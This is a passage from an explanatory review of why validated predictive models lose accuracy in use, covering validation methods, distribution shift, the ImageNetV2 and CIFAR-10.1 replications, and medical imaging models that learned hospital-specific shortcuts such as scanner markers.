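# Deployed predictive models whose validated track records did not carry over

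## What a validated track record measures

A predictive model uses facts about a case to estimate something nobody yet knows about it, such as whether a patient will die within a month or what a house will sell for. Its developers take past cases with recorded outcomes (the training data), choose the rule whose estimates come closest to those outcomes, and then test it. The model's track record is the accuracy it has shown so far, in tests or in use, and people who deploy the model cite that record as a reason to rely on it for new cases.

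The best-documented cases of models that had good records and then did badly include image classifiers, a hospital sepsis alert, Google Flu Trends, pandemic forecasts, credit scores and house purchases by Zillow, an American property company. Judging any of them requires knowing what the record consisted of, because "validated" can refer to many kinds of test, some of them very weak. Much of the careful thinking about this comes from medicine. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and note that clinicians routinely use very few of the models that researchers build.

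### Measures of accuracy

Most of these models return a risk score, and the user picks the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that get an alert. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that get none. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. All three measures change when the user changes the threshold.

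The AUC, which clinical writers often call the c statistic, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Because only the ordering matters, halving every risk estimate would leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which the AUC does not measure. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% will go on to have the event.

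A model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) took a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients from one region of a large trial, and applied it to the trial's other 38,642 patients. The AUC was a respectable 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction. But the model overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 0.2. Anyone using it to pick out the sickest patients would have relied on those overestimates.

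Positive predictive value can fall sharply even when a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, suppose a hypothetical alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is run on 10,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A (10% ill) | Hospital B (1% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts (80% of the ill) | 800 | 80 |
| Healthy patients | 9,000 | 9,900 |
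| False alerts (10% of the healthy) | 900 | 990 |
| All alerts | 1,700 | 1,070 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 7.5% |

In general, if π is the frequency of the outcome,

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

Sales material with the figures 80% and 90% would be accurate in both hospitals, but nurses in B would still find that more than nine in ten alerts were false. The AUC would also be the same in both, because it compares one ill patient with one healthy patient, regardless of how many there are of each. Calibration would be worse in B, because a model that attached "47% risk" to every alert would be right in A but far too high in B.

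### Kinds of test

The weakest test scores a model on its own training data. A flexible model can fit accidents of the sample (overfitting), and its score then overstates how well it will perform on new data. To measure this effect, Collins and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients from a trauma trial and fitted a model for death within 28 days to each, deliberately including ten meaningless predictors. A model built on all 20,207 patients had an AUC of 0.815. On small samples, a model's AUC on its own training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

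Internal validation corrects for this by testing on data held back from the same source and period. The developer may set aside a random part of the cases, called the held-out set, or use cross-validation. In cross-validation, the developer divides the cases into, say, ten groups, builds the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each group has been the test set once. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Collins and colleagues, who are clinical statisticians, advise against a single random split, partly because it wastes data and partly because a developer who dislikes the result can split again. They still accept it for models too complex to refit many times, provided both parts are very large.

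No form of internal validation can reveal a flaw common to the whole dataset, because the held-back patients' data come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the rest. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, a guide to research on prognosis, calls the random split methodologically weak because its two halves differ in time and place only by chance.

Temporal validation tests a model on cases from the same place in a different period, normally a later one. It can show whether accuracy has begun to slip, but not how the model would perform elsewhere. Strict external validation tests the unchanged model at a site or in a population that played no part in building it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, use the term more loosely and also count later patients from the same hospital, so models qualify more easily.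 *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a review of models for gestational diabetes, found 103 models, of which 12 had an external validation. Nine of those 12 had been validated at the same centre in a different period, and independent researchers had validated none.

Even a strict external validation is evidence about only one site. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from covid-19 in hospital that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but in a new group the AUC could be expected to fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths between 0.23 and 1.89. A developer who had run only one of those 24 tests could have concluded that the model performed very well or very badly.

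Prospective validation tests the model on cases that arise after its developers have fixed it. It is the only one of these tests that has to use the data as they come in. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes one such test, at the University of Michigan's hospital, of a model that predicts *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients catch in hospital. From July 2020 to June 2021 the model scored 26,864 hospital stays daily. The care teams did not see the scores, so the study could not show what happens once staff act on them. This matters because if doctors treat the high-risk patients successfully, fewer of them fall ill, which makes the model's predictions wrong. Van Calster and colleagues regard this problem as particularly hard.

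### The same-distribution guarantee

All of these tests rely on the same mathematics. The true error of a model f, written R(f), is its average error over the whole population of cases. Nobody can observe R(f), but a developer can observe R̂(f), the average error on a test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the conditions that must hold before R̂(f) can stand in for R(f): the test cases had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from the same distribution as the population, and there are enough of them.

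The third condition is the easy one. For errors scored between 0 and 1 and a test set of m cases, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

At 95% confidence the margin is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 test cases and 1.4 points for 10,000.

Developers can break the first condition without being dishonest. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example in which a developer generates k predictors that guess at random, keeps those that beat 50% on the test set, and combines them by vote. The vote beats chance by a margin of the order of √(k/n) on that test set of n cases, but does no better than chance on new cases. A research community that reuses one test set for years runs a milder version of the same risk.

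The second condition matters most when a model is put to use. The guarantee covers future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the test cases, and a bigger test set does not ensure that they do. Testing a model on ten million patients from hospital A gives a very precise estimate of its performance there, but does not establish how it will perform at another hospital.

### Three kinds of shift

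When the data in use differ from the data behind the model, statisticians speak of distribution shift. To sort the possibilities they write the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y in two equivalent ways, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) does:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y|x), stays the same. The online textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons.

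In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Influenza produces the same coughs and fevers in January as in July, but in January far more of the people who cough have it. The two hospitals in the table above differ by label shift, which is why sensitivity, specificity and AUC stayed the same while positive predictive value and calibration got worse.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. The textbook's example is that the same soft drink has different names in different regions of the United States. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common case. After such a change, an applicant with the same file is a different risk.

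Real changes usually combine a shift in a model's inputs with a shift in how those inputs relate to the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues report an example from EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, using 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Patients grew older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, so the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The relation between the inputs and the outcome seems to have changed too, since surgery and anaesthesia had improved. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would not have noticed that predicted deaths went from about 1.4 times the observed number to 2.7 times.

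One also cannot always tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), one cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift using data alone. The textbook gives a more drastic case, in which the correct label for every cat changes to "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same. Without new labels, this is indistinguishable from no change.

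### A changed world, or a test of something else

When a model's accuracy drops in use, people call it a "failure after a shift", but the phrase covers two different situations. The world may have changed after an adequate test, or it may have stayed the same and the test had never measured what users relied on.

In the Michigan study, Ötles and colleagues separated the effect of the change in data source from the effect of the passage of time. Their earlier test had used records from a research database, which receives its data a day to a week late and after more processing. The live system had to use whatever was on file within eight hours. After the prospective year ended, they extracted that year's data again from the research database. They could then compare the unchanged model's results on the earlier test, the live data and the re-extracted data.

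| Data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better. The first two rows differ in time, and the last two differ only in the source of the data. The AUC did not fall over the year, but it fell by 0.016 with the switch to the live feed. Nearly all of the worsening in the Brier score came from the passage of time. The total drop in AUC, 0.011, was not statistically significant, so the study is better as a demonstration of method than as proof of a serious decline. Positive predictive value, already low because fewer than 1% of patients catch the infection, fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

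An anecdote in *Environment and Distribution Shift* is a purer example of the second situation. A start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, even on held-out data, by picking up differences in age, hormones or diet. It could then have failed in a clinic even if nothing had changed since it was validated. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a wider claim only together with further assumptions, and that whoever makes the claim must provide evidence for them. The assumption that failed here was that the healthy people sampled resembled the healthy people doctors would send for the blood test.

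The distinction affects what one can fairly expect of the people involved. A careful reader of the test's design could have noticed before launch that it measured the wrong thing. But if the record was sound until the world changed, only evidence of that change could have warned them.

### What counts as a warning sign

A warning sign is a fact available before a failure that gave reason to doubt that the track record would carry over. Because it is easy to find remarks afterward that seem to have predicted the failure, we need to check whether the fact was available beforehand, who had access to it, and whether it pointed to that particular failure.

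The objection to the start-up's use of samples from students passes the test. Anyone who knew where the samples came from, including the company, could have seen the problem, and the textbook reports that the company was told about it when it asked for a classifier. The source of the samples also pointed directly to the fault. Ötles and colleagues doubt that anyone could have foreseen, a year ahead, what a pandemic would do to infection control in hospitals, so criticizing a 2019 model for not accounting for the pandemic fails the first question. The published statement by Van Calster and colleagues that every prediction model has an implicit expiry date is true, but it applies equally to the models that kept working, so it fails the third.

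The second question is often the hardest to answer from outside. Collins and colleagues suspect that journals publish mostly favourable external validations and that developers are slow to report poor ones. They also point out that independent researchers may be unable to test a proprietary model at all. In such cases, the hospital that buys the model has only the published AUC, though the developer may have the information that would settle the question.

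## Image benchmarks collected a second time

The smallest change anyone has studied in detail is replacing a test set with a new one collected the same way. Researchers did this for two standard image benchmarks, and every model scored lower on the closest copies they could make than on the originals.

CIFAR-10, published in 2009, is a set of 60,000 color images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, which therefore serve as the test set. By 2018 researchers had been tuning models against both test sets for most of a decade, so the models might have worked well only on those particular images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs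 and colleagues, 2018) tested this possibility for CIFAR-10.

### How the new sets came about

CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords, many of which had been left unused. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and filled the new set in nearly the same proportions. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates under the original labeling instructions, and another reviewed them. After removing near-duplicates, they kept about 2,000 images, now known as CIFAR-10.1. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was final.

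A year later the same team did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). They returned to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all of the validation images. They searched for each class name and its synonyms among photographs from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release, and for some classes the following year too. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might have used a model trained on ImageNet and so favored pictures that such models already classify correctly. The searches returned 208,145 candidate images.

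Many search results are blurred or irrelevant. ImageNet's makers had filtered these out by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to click the images in a grid that showed the class. Recht and colleagues did the same, with 48 images to a grid and at least ten workers for each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who click it. The team also mixed old validation images into the grids so that the same workers judged both old and new images.

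They then drew three test sets, each with ten images per class. For MatchedFrequency, the closest copy of the original, they sorted the old images of each class into five bands of selection frequency and took new images in the same proportions. For Threshold0.7, they drew from all candidates with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten candidates in each class with the highest selection frequency. In the table, top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a model's top prediction matches the label.

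| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The images in all three new sets came from one pool, and the researchers checked every label by hand, but average accuracy is about 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest. If they had published only TopImages, readers would have concluded that ImageNet models keep their full accuracy on new images.

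### Lower scores, same order

MatchedFrequency is the set people usually mean by ImageNetV2. Model accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on it, and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set. The best ImageNet model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Under the top-5 rule, which counts an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses is right, the best model fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of ImageNet's annual competition had scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so by this measure the drop equaled about five years of progress.

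The ranking hardly moved. A straight line predicts the new score from the old one quite closely:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than one, so models that scored higher on the old images lost fewer points on the new ones. Two ImageNet models ten points apart on the old images should be about eleven points apart on the new ones, and two CIFAR-10 models with the same initial gap should be about seventeen points apart.

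The better models look less reliable when they are compared by error rate instead of accuracy. In the 2018 study, one strong CIFAR-10 network's error rate tripled on the new images, from 3.4% to 10.2%. The error rate of a weaker network, of the common VGG type, slightly more than doubled, from 7.0% to 15.1%. A user who chose the strong network for its low error rate would have underestimated its errors by a larger factor.

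### Three possible sources of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the difference in error between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts. Write L for the error rate, D for the population behind the old set, and D′ for the population behind the new one. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, is the amount by which years of tuning on S have led the old error to be underestimated. The middle bracket, the distribution gap, is the difference between the two populations. The last bracket, the generalization gap, is random variation from drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images it should stay within about one point, so it cannot account for the eleven-point difference.

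A single model's scores can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but the team had dozens of models from a decade of research. If the field had been fitting its models to the old images, later models should have been fitted more closely, because their designers could build on everything that had already worked on the test set. Their gains should then have shrunk on the new images, flattening the line that relates new scores to old ones, but the line got steeper. Retuning a CIFAR-10 model's settings recovered only half a point, and near-duplicates between CIFAR-10's training and test images explained at most one point.

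Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this argument cannot rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the order and the slope would be the same. Ruling that out would require images from the original collection that someone had withheld at the time, and they knew of none. They concluded that the distribution gap was the most likely cause, and that the new images were slightly harder in some way they could not describe.

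### Noise in the selection frequencies

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason why the new images were harder. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would click an image. The errors average out over a whole dataset, but Recht and colleagues had used the estimates to choose images, and the errors biased that choice toward harder ones.

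An invented example shows how. Suppose there are two sorts of image: clear ones, which 90% of workers would click, and doubtful ones, which 60% would click. Because ImageNet has already been filtered, suppose 80% of its images are clear, compared with 20% of the raw Flickr candidates. Ten workers view each image in a sample of 10,000 from each source, and we look at the images that exactly eight of them click. By the binomial formula, the probability of exactly eight clicks is 0.194 for a clear image and 0.121 for a doubtful one.

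| Images with exactly 8 clicks out of 10 | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,550 | 387 |
| Doubtful | 242 | 967 |
| Share that are clear | 86% | 29% |

Matching on clicks substitutes a Flickr image with eight clicks out of ten for an ImageNet image with the same count, but most of these Flickr images are doubtful ones that reached eight by chance. If thousands of workers looked at both groups, they would click the ImageNet images about 86% of the time and the Flickr images about 69%. Rechecking the original clicks would not reveal this difference, because both groups have a click rate of exactly 80% in that data.

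Assigning more workers to each image reduces the bias but never removes it. In a simplified model of the procedure with n workers per image, Engstrom and colleagues show that a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has the intended selection frequencies, while the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The parameters α and β describe the shape of that pool. When α = β = 2, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

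Engstrom and colleagues then paid forty new workers per image to judge both sets. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the old images and 73% for the new. The new workers' judgments reversed the order, giving 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Both figures rose, probably because the second team screened its workers. The original data supported the same conclusion. When Engstrom and colleagues used it to repeat the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14.

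Reweighting the new set to match the old one's true selection frequencies shrank the average drop from 11.7 points (± 1.0) to 3.6 (± 1.5). About 70% of the drop therefore occurred because the new set was harder than its makers intended. The correction also weakened the evidence against overuse by lowering the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), although overuse predicts a slope below one. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 3.6 points comes from overuse, and some of it may come from further bias. For instance, two generations of annotators had approved the old images, but only one had approved the new ones.

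None of this makes the lower scores wrong, because the models did worse on pictures that people could still name. Photographs taken in ordinary use also aren't screened for whether ten people would agree on what they show.

### Whether people find the new images harder

Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to classify the images that the most models had got wrong, roughly 5% of each of the original and new CIFAR-10 test sets. The students' accuracy averaged 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images.

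*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared human and model accuracy on the old and new images much more thoroughly. Many ImageNet pictures show several things, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug, but the official label names only one. Three of the researchers therefore checked whether each distinct guess that 72 models had made on about 40,000 old and new images was correct. Five people then trained on the 1,000 classes and labeled 1,000 images from each set, in random order. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

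| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate of the five people | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Each of the five people scored within one percentage point on the two test sets, while every model lost 5 to 8 points. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person was more than 99% accurate on both sets, while the best network fell from 95% to 89%. All five people co-wrote the study, and three of them had seen the test images while reviewing the labels, although they then did not look at the data for six months. The scores of the two who had never seen the images were just as stable.

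The steady human score and the finding that the new images are harder can both be true. Selection frequency records how often paid workers click an image while scanning a grid of 48, and they may miss one because the object is small or oddly posed. Someone who has studied the classes and takes their time will still recognize it. The new set can therefore be harder for hurried workers and for networks without being much harder for careful people, whose steady score shows that the pictures contained the information needed.

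In the most recent large comparison, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 networks, including newer designs that scored close to 89% on the original images. All of them scored lower on ImageNetV2, by roughly 6 to 14 points. When the team accepted any valid label, the drop ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one. They conclude that most of the original drop comes from counting only one label per image as correct.

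That claim is stronger than their labels support. One team produced the extra labels for the old images, and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) supplied those for the new ones. By these labels, 16% of the old images and 48% of the new ones have more than one correct answer. Shankar and colleagues, who judged a sample of both sets, put the shares at 30.0% and 34.4%. If the second team accepted labels more readily, models had more ways to be right on the new images, and the gap would close even if they were no better at recognizing things. When one group of people judged both sets, the models of 2020 still lost 5 to 8 points. The best newer networks may well have narrowed the gap, but labels from two different teams cannot show by how much.

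### Accuracy on the line

Researchers have been at least as interested in the linear relationship between old and new scores as in the drop. The relationship is closer to linear on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction a of the area to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line would appear, and they stress that it is only an illustration. Each image has a difficulty τ, and across a test set these difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a skill s and gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the images gives

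accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

On the probit scale, then, accuracy on any one test set is a straight-line function of skill. Two sets with different μ and σ give two straight lines in the same s, and so one score is a straight-line function of the other:

Φ⁻¹(new) = u · Φ⁻¹(old) + v,

where u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

The last column below is calculated from the old scores alone, assuming that the new CIFAR-10 images are harder on average but no more varied (u = 1) and that v = −0.45.

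| CIFAR-10 model | Old set | New set | New set, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| Weakest model (random features) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The same rise in difficulty for every model comes close to reproducing the drops of 3, 8 and 15 points on CIFAR-10, because a model near 100% has few borderline images and so loses fewer points. The steep slope on CIFAR-10 therefore does not show that better models are more robust. The ImageNet figures support this reading, since the best network lost slightly more on the probit scale (0.36) than AlexNet did (0.31).

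Miller and colleagues named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and found it in many other pairs of datasets, including satellite images and wildlife camera pictures, and for models of very different design. They also found exceptions, such as tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, where models' scores on familiar hospitals predicted their performance much less well. Teney and colleagues (2022) later reported real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data.

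The formula assumes that every classifier ranks the images in the same order of difficulty, so such exceptions may occur when classifiers rank them differently. The assumption is plausible for networks that learned from the same million pictures. The five people in the study by Shankar and colleagues did not share the networks' order, and their results were well above the models' line. Two networks that rely on different cues may also rank the images differently.

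### Freshly written tests for language models

Contamination of the training data can inflate language models' scores, which was less of a worry with image classifiers. The models learn from text collected across the web, which may include the test questions and their answers. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write about a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. The leading models of the time did about as well on both sets, but several families of weaker models did clearly worse on the new one. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to have larger drops in score.

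This is the kind of adaptivity gap that Recht and colleagues looked for in image models and did not find. It also varied between model families, so here even the ranking on the old test was partly misleading. The models in the study are long out of date, but the method still applies, because newly written questions cannot have been in the training data of a model that already exists.

### What could be foreseen

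Nobody could have predicted the size of the accuracy drop from the existing images. Recht and colleagues tried cross-validation on the old ImageNet images, and a ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of about 92.6% on each of five new splits, compared with 92.5% on the official one. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 84.7%. They also trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between old and new images lowered most models' accuracy by 4 to 15 points but was too subtle for these networks to detect.

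The one visible warning sign was that the publications on ImageNet did not state how much agreement among workers an image needed in each class. Some classes also had unclear boundaries. Workers asked for nails, the fastener, also clicked fingernails. A careful reader could have seen by 2012 that "83% on ImageNet" referred to pictures that had passed an unstated filter, and that a stricter or looser filter would change the figure. The published margins of error, a fraction of a point, covered only random variation in which images were sampled. Readers therefore had a reason to doubt the level of accuracy, but this gave them no way to tell whether it would rise or fall and no reason to doubt the ranking of the models.

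Of any two networks, the one with the higher old score was nearly always the better one, but a promise of 83% accuracy based on those scores would have been about eleven points too high. These were benchmark models, and the studies describe no customers who relied on them. Conditions had also hardly changed, since the new ImageNet photographs came from the same website, a year or two later.

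## Medical models that relied on hospital-specific cues

Differences between hospitals, such as the make of the scanner, are often easier to identify than those between the old and new ImageNet photographs, which nobody could specify exactly. Some of these hospital differences correlate with illness, so a model can score well by detecting the scanner instead of the illness. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Most of the models below were built for research, so any harm to patients is largely hypothetical.

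### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner and everyone else in a department that has a machine of another make. Pneumonia is then more common in the portable images. Each machine also leaves traces in its images, such as the contrast or the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. A model trained to detect pneumonia tends to learn these traces because they lower its error on the training images, often more easily than a faint shadow on the lung does. The model also does well on the internal test, because the held-out images come from the same two machines. At a hospital that uses one machine for everybody, the traces no longer help it predict who has pneumonia.

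One can calculate how much such a cue is worth. Pool the patients of hospitals A and B, and score everyone from A above everyone from B without looking at a single image. If p is the share of ill patients who come from A, q is the share of healthy patients who come from A, and ties count as half, then

AUC = (1 + p − q) / 2.

This rule scores 0.5 when A supplies the same share of the ill as of the healthy, and 1 when A supplies all of the ill and none of the healthy.

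### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together, and kept the Indiana images for external validation.

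| Training images | Internal AUC | AUC at the other large site | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five external scores were significantly lower than the internal ones. The other two were from Indiana, which had only 39 images with pneumonia, so a real drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

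The model trained on both hospitals had by far the best internal record, but its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It was no better at finding pneumonia within either hospital than the single-hospital models. The extra accuracy came from comparing patients across hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, partly because most Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

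The AUC is based on pairs of ill and healthy patients, which the table below groups by hospital. The shares of pairs come from the case counts, and the model is assumed to always rank a Mount Sinai image above an NIH image.

| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 80.5% |
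| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% |

The weighted average is 0.929, almost the same as the model's 0.931. After outside review, the team also scored a rule that ignores the images and ranks patients by hospital alone. Its AUC was 0.861, higher than any single-hospital model achieved on its own hospital's images.

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the token's style helped the network identify the hospital. Cropping out the token would not have prevented this, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

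Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the risk either. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency-department images from its inpatient images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colors. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%).

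The team built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem. Overall prevalence was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
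| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but the pattern is what one would expect if the networks were using the hospital as a cue.

Pooling hospitals can still be reasonable. The model trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai images also had the highest AUC in Indiana, although with 39 cases that could be luck. It would have been a mistake to quote 0.931 as the accuracy to expect elsewhere. Anyone who had the labels and knew each image's source could have calculated the hospital-only score before training a network. Only the Mount Sinai team could have done this for the pooled data, because NIH's images were public but Mount Sinai's were not.

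### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020 several research groups trained networks to detect covid-19 using positive images that all came from one source and negative images that all came from another. A model could get a perfect score on such data by recognizing the source, without detecting any sign of the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on 408 positive images from a public collection of journal figures and other online pictures, and on negatives from NIH's 112,120 chest X-rays. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the original ones. Although the Spanish positives and negatives came from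 the same region, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

The team considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better. The labels might also have been mismatched, because journal figures might show unusually obvious cases, whereas a Spanish patient could test positive and have a clear X-ray. The team therefore tried counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19. The drop remained, so mismatched labels are an unlikely cause.

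They then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To check whether the markers mattered, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of covid-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This test covers one pair of images, so it shows that a marker can dominate a prediction but not how often it does.

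Readers of the original papers could have spotted the fault, because the papers named their data sources and Zech and colleagues had warned of this particular failure in 2018. Outsiders could test the models on data from elsewhere once the Spanish team released its covid-19 images in June 2020, and DeGrave and colleagues ran their whole study on public data.

### Hip fractures, scanners and circumstances

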